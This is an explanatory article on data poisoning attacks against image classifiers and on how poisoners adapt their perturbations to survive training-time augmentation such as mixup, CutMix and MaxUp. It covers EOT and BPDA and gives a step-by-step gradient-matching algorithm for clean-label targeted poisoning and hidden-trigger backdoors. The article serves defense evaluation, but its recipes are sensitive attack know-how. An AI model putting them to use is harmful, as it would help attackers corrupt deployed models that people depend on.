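# Data poisons built to survive data augmentation

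## Data poisoning, data augmentation and adaptive attacks

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained machine-learning model behaves. In image classification, the poisoner usually makes small changes to the pixels of some training images. Image classifiers are also routinely trained with data augmentation. On each pass through the data, the training program shifts an image, mirrors it, blanks out part of it or blends it with another image, so that the model trains on a slightly different version each time. Practitioners adopted augmentation because it raises accuracy on new images, but it also weakens many poisons. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a defense that requires only a small change to the training code.

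However, a poisoner can anticipate the augmentation and design the alterations to survive it. Whether this defeats the defense depends on the kinds of poison and augmentation. Papers use different names for the two parties, partly because some people who poison data are attackers and others are protecting their own photographs. Here, "poisoner" means whoever alters the data, and "trainer" means whoever trains a model on it.

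### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. Its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives wrong labels or gives right labels with low confidence. Each step uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The poisoner can only change the data before training, and the trainer then minimizes the loss on the changed data.

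Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as one optimization problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i^{t}, \theta(\Delta)),\, y_i^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

It is easier to start with the second line, which is the trainer's optimization problem. There are $N$ training images. Image $x_i$ has label $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the perturbation that the poisoner has added to its pixel values. $F(x, \theta)$ is the classifier's output for an image $x$ with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from a given label. The trainer looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss ("arg min" means the minimizing parameters). These parameters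 depend on the perturbations inside the sum, so they are written as $\theta(\Delta)$.

The first line belongs to the poisoner. The images $x_i^{t}$ are $T$ test images of the poisoner's choosing, and $y_i^{\text{adv}}$ are the wrong labels that the poisoner wants for them. The sum is small when the trained model gives those labels. The set $\mathcal{C}$ holds the limits on the poisoner:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\Delta : \|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; \Delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i > P\}$$

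The attacker may change only $P$ of the $N$ training images and may move each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation bound. The share $P/N$ is the poison budget. In Borgnia and colleagues' experiments on targeted poisoning, the bound is 16/255 and the budget is 1%. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, that means 500 altered images in which each color value moves by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered images still match their labels, so a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. Researchers call such images clean-label poisons.

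To solve the problem exactly, the poisoner would have to differentiate through the whole training run to calculate how changing any one pixel would shift the final parameters. Researchers have done this for simpler models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, but Geiping and colleagues describe it as intractable for deep networks. The poisoner therefore trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the trainer's, and uses it to optimize an approximation. The poisoner also does not know the trainer's random starting parameters, the order of the images or how each image will be randomly augmented.

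Augmentation changes the second line. A trainer who applies a random transformation $A$ to each image minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_A\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(A(x_i + \Delta_i), \theta),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the random draws. (Augmentations that blend images transform the labels as well.) The model seldom meets the altered image in the exact form that the poisoner computed, and a poisoner who leaves $A$ out has solved a different problem from the trainer's.

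### Three goals

The formula as it stands describes targeted poisoning, usually with a single target image ($T = 1$). Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants the system to label one particular bag as safe, and can alter only a small part of the training set. A human reviewer approves the altered images. The system performs well on its validation data, goes into service and makes no unusual errors until that bag arrives. The attacker cannot alter the test image and must choose it in advance.

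A backdoor lifts the second restriction at a price. The poisoner plants a weakness that a trigger, often a small colored patch, will later set off in any image of a chosen class, but must then be able to place the trigger on test images. Ordinary backdoors put the patch into the training data, where an inspection may reveal it. In a hidden-trigger backdoor the patch never appears there. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, keep the trainer's line and replace the poisoner's with

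$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x + p,\, \theta(\Delta)),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the distribution of images in the source class, $p$ is the patch and $y_t$ is the label that the poisoner wants. A model might classify dogs correctly, for instance, yet label the same dogs as cats once they carry the patch. The poisoner is again an attacker, and the perturbations have to work for a whole class of unseen images.

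The third goal is to make a data set useless for training, and here the poisoner may be the person whom the pictures show. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, consider people who post photographs online and do not want companies to train on them. They call the poisoner the "defender". This person can alter only their own share of the data, must keep a selfie fit for use as a profile picture, and cannot revise the image after posting it. Success means that a model trained on the altered data does badly on clean test images. In the two-level form, the poisoner would ask for a high loss on those test images. Huang and colleagues take an indirect route and solve

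$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $f'$ is the surrogate model with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the noise added to an image and $\varepsilon$ is typically 8/255. Both minimizations push the same loss down. Once the noise has brought the loss on an image close to zero, the image gives the model almost no reason to change its parameters. In their main experiments the noise covers the entire training set, a far larger budget than the 1% or so usual for the other two goals. The moral positions are also reversed: augmentation that removes this noise helps a trainer get around the owner's refusal.

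### The augmentations

The standard augmentation for CIFAR-10 is a random crop and a flip. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes adding a border of 4 blank pixels to the 32 × 32 image, cutting out a random 32 × 32 window, and mirroring it left to right half of the time. This allows 81 window positions and, with mirroring, 162 versions of each image. The paper also introduces cutout, which sets a randomly placed square to zero (16 × 16 pixels for CIFAR-10) and leaves the label unchanged. The square may extend partly past the edge of the image.

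Mixup blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, along with their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

Each time, the program draws a new ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every ratio is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, one image almost always dominates, and training becomes nearly the same as training without mixup. The scheme extends to $k$ images, with $\tilde{x} = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ and weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one; four-way mixup uses $k = 4$.

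CutMix pastes instead of blending. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

where $M$ is a grid of ones with a rectangle of zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle takes $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ of the image's width and the same fraction of its height, so that the pasted area is $1 - \lambda$ of the whole and the label follows the area. If $\lambda = 0.75$, a 16 × 16 piece of a cat replaces a quarter of a 32 × 32 dog, and the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat.

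MaxUp is a rule for choosing among augmented copies. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, generate $m$ random versions $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ of each image and train only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le m} \mathcal{L}(x'_i, \theta)\Big]$$

They use four copies in their ImageNet experiments. The copies can come from any augmentation, such as cutout or CutMix.

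An example with a row of four pixels shows what each method does to a poison. The row comes from a picture of a dog and has values 80, 120, 160, 200, to which the poisoner adds +16, +16, −16, −16. The matching row in an unaltered picture of a cat is 40, 40, 200, 200.

| Augmentation | Row that the model sees | What remains of the perturbation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96, 136, 144, 184 | +16, +16, −16, −16 | dog |
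| Flip | 184, 144, 136, 96 | −16, −16, +16, +16 | dog |
| Crop, one pixel off center | 0, 96, 136, 144 | 0, +16, +16, −16 | dog |
| Cutout of the right half | 96, 136, 0, 0 | +16, +16, 0, 0 | dog |
| Mixup, λ = 0.5 | 68, 88, 172, 192 | +8, +8, −8, −8 | half dog, half cat |
| CutMix, λ = 0.5 | 96, 136, 200, 200 | +16, +16, 0, 0 | half dog, half cat |
| MaxUp over two cutouts | 0, 0, 144, 184 | 0, 0, −16, −16 | dog |

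The last row uses hypothetical model losses of 0.4 with the right half blank and 1.1 with the left half blank, so MaxUp trains on the second version.

These methods have little downside for the trainer. Yun and colleagues report that CutMix raised the accuracy of a common network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, from 76.3% to 78.6%, so many trainers would use it even if they weren't thinking about poisons.

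### Why augmentation might weaken a poison

The table illustrates one explanation, which is that the perturbation reaches the model displaced, incomplete or faint. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that a poison works through a small set of altered images, whose effect fades when the trainer mixes them with others that are probably clean. Augmentations differ in how much of the perturbation they destroy. Crops and flips move it along with the picture it was made for. Mixup weakens it but keeps all of it in view, whereas CutMix and cutout remove pieces. CutMix can also cut up a visible backdoor patch, but this advantage does not carry over directly to hidden-trigger attacks, because their training images contain no patch.

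The other explanation concerns the model. A targeted poison leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, so its effect has to be local. The model's decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where its answer switches from one class to another. Borgnia and colleagues compare the poison's effect to gerrymandering, because the boundary bends around the target and encloses it in a small pocket of the wrong class. A smoother boundary leaves less room for such pockets. Mixup smooths the boundary by training the model to change its answer gradually along the line between any two training images. Zhang and colleagues found that at points on these lines, a network trained with mixup made fewer stray predictions and reacted less sharply to changes in its input.

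They also tested memorization directly by replacing half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. An ordinary network fitted nearly all the false labels and ended training with a test error of 44.6%. A network trained with very strong mixup ($\alpha = 32$) fitted few of them and ended at 12.7%. This supports the idea that mixup makes isolated errors hard to learn, although random labels are a much cruder disturbance than an optimized perturbation.

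For MaxUp there is a theorem. Gong and colleagues take the case in which the augmentation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image. To first order, each noisy copy changes the loss by the product of the noise and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Averaged over many copies these changes cancel, since the noise is as likely to point up the slope as down. The maximum does not cancel, because it selects the copy whose noise happens to point most steeply uphill. The expected MaxUp loss is therefore

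$$\mathcal{L}(x, \theta) + c_{m,\sigma} \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)\|_2 + O(\sigma^2)$$

where $c_{m,\sigma}$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. The middle term is a penalty on steepness, and ordinary averaged augmentation lacks it. Borgnia and colleagues cite this result to explain why MaxUp blunts targeted poisons. They combined MaxUp with cutout, however, and the theorem covers only small Gaussian noise, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for their case.

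If augmentation protects only by displacing the perturbation, a poisoner who plans ahead can look for one that works in many positions. If it protects by making the model smoother, it is harder to get around, because rearranging the perturbation doesn't change what the trained network can easily represent. Smoothness should matter less for unlearnable examples, which are meant to lower accuracy everywhere and don't need a small misclassified region around a single target.

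### Adaptive and non-adaptive tests

In a non-adaptive test of a defense, the poisoner prepares the data without accounting for the defense, which the trainer then applies. In an adaptive test, the poisoner knows about the defense and optimizes against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense has been completely specified and limited only by the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender may keep a key secret but not the method. Fresh random draws count as a legitimate secret, so the poisoner may know that the trainer uses CutMix and with which settings, but not where the rectangle will fall on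 a given image.

Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Even an adaptive test can miss a stronger attack that nobody tried. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen published defenses they examined, although almost all had come with adaptive evaluations. All three papers deal with attacks on finished models at test time. Their advice also applies to poisoning, but with an important difference. The poisoner has to act first, and once the data are out, the trainer can still pick an augmentation that the poisoner never considered.

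The word "adaptive" also covers attacks of unequal strength. Borgnia and colleagues train the surrogate model with the trainer's augmentation and then compute the poisons on it. A more thorough attack also applies random transformations to the poisoned images during the optimization and seeks a perturbation that works on average, which is called expectation over transformation. Geiping and colleagues already use random crops and flips in this way. When their poisons serve as the "non-adaptive" attack in a test of mixup, they have therefore been optimized to survive crops and flips, though not mixup.

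To test whether augmentation still protects a model when the poisoner expects it, researchers mainly measure the attack success rate for the two kinds of attack. This is the share of attempts (or of test images with the trigger) in which the model gives the poisoner's label. For unlearnable examples, they measure accuracy on clean test images. A low success rate applies only to the attacks tried so far, whereas a certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size.

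Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. A typical experiment trains a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and repeats the attack with 20 different targets, so each target accounts for five percentage points of the success rate. Tests on ImageNet are fewer and sometimes smaller. Borgnia and colleagues, for example, averaged theirs over ten trials. With so few trials, a ten-point gap between two augmentations may be due to chance.

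## How a perturbation is optimized through random augmentation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) began as a way to attack trained classifiers with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Early adversarial examples often stopped working after a small rotation or a change of lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues overcame this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) by including the transformations in the optimization. Poisoners later borrowed the method because a trainer's random crops and flips pose much the same problem.

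### The averaged objective

An ordinary attack looks for an altered image $x'$, close to the original $x$, to which the classifier gives a chosen wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$ with high probability. EOT asks for a high value on average over random transformations $A$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_A\big[\log P(y^{\text{adv}} \mid A(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_A\big[d(A(x'), A(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

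Here $d$ measures the visible difference between two images. Athalye and colleagues measure it after the transformation because they want to limit how different the classifier's input looks. Poisoners use a simpler limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel on the stored image, which is what a human reviewer would inspect.

To improve $x'$ step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of an average over a huge number of transformations. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, but the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample will do. If $\ell$ is the quantity to optimize, then

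$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(x'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_A\big[\nabla_{x'} \, \ell(A(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \nabla_{x'} \, \ell(A_j(x'))$$

At each step, the program draws $J$ new transformations, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image along the mean gradient. It then clips the image back into the allowed range.

Each optimization step can use a small sample of random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 for rendered three-dimensional objects and saved time by reusing up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

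It matters more that the optimization keeps drawing new transformations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines a defense that enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it with a random border. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of these patterns, and the classifier still labeled 32.8% of the images correctly. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which keeps drawing new patterns, reduced that accuracy to 0.0%. The earlier attack had found perturbations that worked only for the few patterns in its set.

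Athalye and colleagues tested expectation over transformation (EOT) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and added noise. Under 1,000 newly drawn transformations per photograph, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed a plastic turtle with an optimized surface pattern, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A single perturbation can therefore withstand a wide range of transformations, at least when the attacker has access to the finished model, which a poisoner does not.

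### Passing the gradient through a crop or a shift

For any of this to work, the program must be able to trace a change in the loss back through the transformation to the stored pixels. Crops and shifts allow this if the program treats them as a form of sampling. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, worked out the formulas for a different purpose, a network that learns to crop and rotate its own input. Each pixel $i$ of the new image takes its value from a location $(x_i, y_i)$ in the old one. This location may fall between pixels, in which case bilinear sampling blends the nearest ones:

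$$V_i = \sum_{n} \sum_{m} U_{nm} \, w_{i,nm}, \qquad w_{i,nm} = \max(0, 1 - |x_i - m|) \, \max(0, 1 - |y_i - n|)$$

$U_{nm}$ is the old pixel in row $n$ and column $m$, and $V_i$ is the new pixel. The weight $w_{i,nm}$ falls from one to zero as the sampling location moves a full pixel away. Since $V_i$ is a weighted sum, its derivative with respect to an old pixel is just that pixel's weight. The chain rule then gives

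$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial U_{nm}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V_i} \, w_{i,nm}$$

Suppose a new pixel takes its value from a point a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 120 to its neighbor with value 160. Its value is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 160 = 130. The gradient is split by the same weights, so if the loss has a gradient of 8 at the new pixel, the first original pixel receives 6 and the second receives 2. When the image shifts by a whole number of pixels, the weights are all zero or one, and the gradient moves back to where the pixel came from. A flip sends it to the mirrored position. A pixel that the crop removes receives no gradient on that draw, but it will on other draws.

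Geiping and colleagues use this method in their targeted poisoning attack. At every optimization step, they randomly choose a shift, a crop and possibly a flip for each poisoned image, resize it to its original resolution by bilinear sampling, and differentiate through the whole operation. Their objective compares training gradients, which adds another layer of differentiation, but the augmentation enters the chain rule in the same way.

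### Steps without a useful gradient

JPEG compression is harder to optimize through because it rounds numbers. Suppose a program rounds pixel values to the nearest ten. Both 83 and 84 become 80, so the gradient at either value is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient would conclude the pixel has no influence, yet raising it to 86 would change the output to 90.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* solves this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program runs the real rounding step when it computes the loss, and substitutes a smooth function when it traces the gradient back. If the step $g$ leaves an image nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is the identity, whose derivative is one. For a classifier $f$ and a current image $\hat{x}$, this gives

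$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker compresses the image, takes the gradient at the compressed version and applies it to the uncompressed one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real operation, because attacks that used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes were many times weaker or failed.

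The same paper tested the technique on a group of defenses that transform an image before classifying it. The strongest of these had kept accuracy above 60% in their designers' tests. EOT alone defeated cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function defeated JPEG compression and reduced color depth. Two other transformations were random and impossible to differentiate, so the attack combined EOT and BPDA. Accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0%.

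A step can also lack a convenient gradient because it contains its own optimization. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs each training image to raise the loss as much as possible within a set radius. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) design protective noise for data that may be used this way. No formula gives the worst perturbation, so they approximate it with a separate search, treat it as a constant and differentiate the rest of the computation.

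### An illustration with two pixels

An invented example with a two-pixel image shows what averaging can and cannot achieve. The poisoner wants to raise a fixed linear score with weights (3, −1), which is three times the first pixel minus the second. This score stands for whatever a real poisoner wants to raise. The only augmentation is a flip, which swaps the two pixels half of the time. The poisoner may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$.

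| Weights of the score | Perturbation | Gain without flip | Gain with flip | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | ε(1, −1) | +4ε | −4ε | 0 |
| (3, −1) | ε(1, 1) | +2ε | +2ε | +2ε |
| (1, −1) | ε(1, −1) | +2ε | −2ε | 0 |
| (1, −1) | ε(1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A poisoner who ignores the flip will choose ε(1, −1), which raises the score by 3ε + ε = 4ε. But after a flip, the negative change falls on the pixel with weight 3 and the score drops by 4ε, so the average effect is zero.

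With EOT, the poisoner averages the gradient without the flip, (3, −1), and the gradient with it, (−1, 3). The mean is (1, 1), so the perturbation is ε(1, 1), which gives a gain of 2ε with or without the flip. The best perturbation for an unflipped image gives 4ε, and the poisoner would need to double the perturbation bound to get back to that gain. Athalye and colleagues observed the same tendency with real images, where an adversarial example that withstands rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also withstand shifts and rescaling.

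If the weights are (1, −1), the two gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which cancel. A perturbation loses in one position whatever it gains in the other, so the poisoner has nothing to optimize, even with full knowledge of the flip. Each draw still produces a sizeable gradient, so the program would keep moving the pixels back and forth, and a longer run would not help.

Real classifiers are not linear, and their gains and losses rarely cancel this exactly. The training loss is also an average over the draws, so a poison that fails on some of them may still shift the model overall. The two outcomes in the table are best read as ends of a range, from a perturbation that survives at reduced strength to one that averages out to nothing.

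### Three ways to adapt

The illustration kept the weights fixed, as in an attack on a finished model, but augmentation during training also changes the weights. If the trainer shows the model every two-pixel image in both orientations, neither pixel position carries more information than the other, and training pushes the two weights toward the same value. With weights (1, 1), the perturbation ε(1, −1) has no effect in either orientation. A poisoner therefore has to predict how augmentation will change both the image and the model, and researchers have adapted their attacks at three points.

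The poisoner can apply expectation over transformation (EOT) to the poisoned images during optimization. Geiping and colleagues draw one random augmentation per image at each of 250 steps, so the perturbation is optimized against many different crops. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten targets and eight newly trained models per target. The attack succeeded every time when neither the poisoner nor the trainer used augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when only the trainer used it, and rose to 91.25% when both did. The standard errors are about 12 and 6 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

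Fu and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging over several random augmentations at each step. They tested noise made with and without EOT against adversarial training with a radius of 2/255. Models trained on the noise made without EOT reached about 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, as they would have on unmodified data. With EOT, accuracy was 25% or 31%, depending on the noise setting. Against ordinary training, EOT helped in one setting and hurt in the other. All these trainers used standard augmentation, so the value of EOT depended on what else the trainer did.

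The poisoner can also train the surrogate model with the trainer's augmentation. Borgnia and colleagues do this when they adapt the attack by Geiping and colleagues to mixup, CutMix and other augmentations. This makes the surrogate more similar to the trainer's model, but it does not by itself require the perturbation to survive being blended or cut.

Borgnia and colleagues report that adapting the attack to two-way mixup raised its success rate from 45% to 73%, but adapting it to CutMix lowered the rate from 75% to 60%. With 20 trials each, the drop may be due to chance. A poisoner who knows about the defense can still use the older attack if it works better, so 75% is the more cautious estimate of the risk under CutMix.

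The remaining option is to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data. An ordinary surrogate has trained only on clean images, while the trainer's model will also learn from the poisons. Souri and colleagues warn that perturbations can overfit to the clean model. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they interrupt the 250 optimization steps four times at even intervals, retrain the surrogate on the current poisons, and continue with its new parameters. On ImageNet, two such retrainings raised the success rate of their hidden-trigger backdoor from 22% to 44%. Retraining accounts for the model's reaction to the poison, which complements the augmentation that Souri and colleagues also use inside the optimization step.

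A random crop adds almost no computation to an optimization step. Training a surrogate with a particular augmentation takes one run, and the poisoner can reuse the surrogate for other targets. Retraining on the poisons takes several runs for each new set, because each set changes the model differently.

### The argument that foresight defeats augmentation

The case against augmentation as a defense rests on four premises:

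1. The poisoner knows which augmentation the trainer will use.
2. The poisoner can compute a usable gradient through it.
3. Some perturbation within the bound works across the augmentation's random draws.
4. A perturbation that works on the surrogate also works on the trainer's model.

If all four claims hold, augmentation gives little protection against a poisoner who plans ahead. Each claim is empirical and may be true for one augmentation but not another. If the claims hold only in part, the attack still succeeds, but less often.

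Of the method's assumptions, the trainer can most easily break the one that the poisoner knows the augmentation, because the trainer can choose it after the poisoner has released the data. EOT does not guarantee that a perturbation will work under transformations outside the distribution that the poisoner optimized over. But rough knowledge may be enough. Athalye and colleagues modeled printing, lighting and camera noise only crudely, and their printed turtle still fooled the classifier in most photographs. An unsure poisoner can also optimize over a wider set of augmentations, but this makes it harder to find a perturbation that works under all of them within the same bound.

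The gradient may be unusable even when the poisoner knows exactly what the trainer will do. An estimate from a few random draws can be too noisy, or BPDA's substitute for the transformation can be too inaccurate. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) identifies BPDA's weak point as the assumption that the transformed image stays close to the original. Mild JPEG compression satisfies this assumption, but a transformation that changes the image drastically does not, so the poisoner would need a better substitute than the identity.

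A defense that relies on this failure is fragile, because the harmful perturbation may still exist and someone may find it another way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses against adversarial examples and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Better optimization cannot help when no suitable perturbation exists, as with the score with weights (1, −1). Athalye and colleagues write that EOT can fail when the perturbation bound is too small or the range of transformations is too large. Their extreme example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no adversarial example could survive. It would also make the image useless for training. A trainer who wants to remove the perturbation must leave enough of the picture to learn from, which limits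 how destructive the augmentations can be.

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix impedes an adaptive poisoner because the poisoner can't predict where the pasted rectangle will fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the position of a random crop is also unpredictable and EOT copes with crops well. The difficulty depends on whether one perturbation can work for most positions of the rectangle, including those that cover much of the perturbation. A poisoner with 500 altered images may have an advantage over someone who attacks a single photograph, because the images act together and the attack can still work if a few of them fail on any given draw.

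Poisons can fail to transfer to the trainer's model for reasons that have little to do with augmentation. Geiping and colleagues computed poisons on a ResNet-18 with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials on another ResNet-18, 36% on a MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on a VGG11, an older design. When they computed the poisons on six models, two of each kind, success on VGG11 rose to 35%. A poisoner can therefore overcome much of this problem by computing poisons on several designs, provided the trainer's design is among them or resembles one of them.

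Fu and colleagues computed noise on a ResNet-18 and found that it had little effect on a DenseNet-121. The noise cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images from about 90% to 48%, but the accuracy of a DenseNet-121 trained the same way fell only from 83.3% to 81.5%. They suspect that this is partly due to the DenseNet itself, which also learned less well from clean data than the other networks, and they leave the question to future work.

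## Gradient matching with augmentation in the loop

*Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching, a targeted attack that Borgnia and colleagues later adapted to mixup and CutMix. The poisoner alters training images so that training on them moves the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with a false label would. While optimizing these alterations, the poisoner applies random crops and flips to the altered images. Geiping and colleagues measured how much this step improves the attack.

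### Copying the target's gradient

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a picture of an otter as a Labrador retriever. A crude method is to add the picture to the training set with the label "Labrador". Deep networks can fit almost any labels, so the model would probably learn the false one. But a reviewer who saw the picture would reject it, and clean-label poisons can't use false labels anyway.

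A training image affects the model only through its gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust each parameter. If slightly altered pictures of real Labradors produce the same gradient as the mislabeled otter, they will have the same influence. The poisoner therefore wants

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \approx \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

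where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. On the left is the gradient of the target with its false label, and on the right is the average gradient of the $P$ poisoned images with their true labels. If the two sides agreed at every set of parameters that the model passes through, each training step that lowered the loss on the poisons would also lower the loss on the mislabeled target.

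The length of a gradient changes dramatically over a training run, so the two sides can hardly agree exactly all the way through. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. Writing $g_t$ for the target's gradient and $g_i$ for the gradient of poisoned image $i$, they minimize

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle g_t, \; \sum_{i} g_i \big\rangle}{\|g_t\| \; \big\|\sum_{i} g_i\big\|}$$

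The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the sum of the poisons' gradients. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so $\mathcal{B}$ ranges from 0 (perfect alignment) to 2.

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the target's gradient is (6, 8) and two poisoned images have gradients (1, 0) and (2, 4). The first image's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the target's. But the two gradients add up to (3, 4), which has the same direction as the target's gradient and half its length, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0. The poisons' gradients only need to match the target's direction when added together, so no single image has to resemble the target.

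When Geiping and colleagues matched the gradients' length as well as their direction, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Matching both worked better only on very narrow networks, with less than a quarter of the usual width.

An older method, feature collision, alters training images until the network's last hidden layer responds to them as it does to the target. This suits retraining only the final part of a finished network. Training from scratch produces a different hidden layer, so the collision may not survive. Gradient matching uses the parameters of every layer. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (Fowl, 2022), a dissertation by one of the inventors of gradient matching, compares the two objectives using the same optimization procedure. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts and feature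 collision in 1.25%.

### The algorithm

The poisoner proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model on clean data, or download one, and freeze its parameters.
2. Select $P$ training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for, such as Labradors.
3. Add a random perturbation within the bound $\varepsilon$ to each selected image.
4. *Augmentation step:* draw a new random shift and crop, and possibly a flip, for each poisoned image, then resample the result to the original resolution.
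5. Compute $\mathcal{B}$ from the gradients of the augmented poisons and of the target.
6. Trace $\mathcal{B}$ back through the augmentation to the stored pixels, adjust the perturbations, and clip them to the bound.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a total of 250 adjustments.
8. Start again from step 3 with new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

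Only the poisoned images go through step 4, because the finished model will receive the target in its original form. The surrogate's parameters are frozen, so the poisoner needs to compute the target's gradient only once.

Step 6 takes the most computation because $\mathcal{B}$ already contains gradients with respect to the parameters, and the program must differentiate these again with respect to the pixels. It does this once per adjustment and only for the poisoned images, so the whole optimization takes about as long as one ordinary pass through the training data. The strongest earlier attack on networks trained from scratch simulated several training steps inside each adjustment and used 24 surrogates. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it required 8,893 passes.

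The restarts in step 8 guard against a poor starting point, since another may lead to better alignment. The poisoner compares the eight results by their alignment on the surrogate, without having to train a new model for each. More restarts raised the success rate even with a single surrogate.

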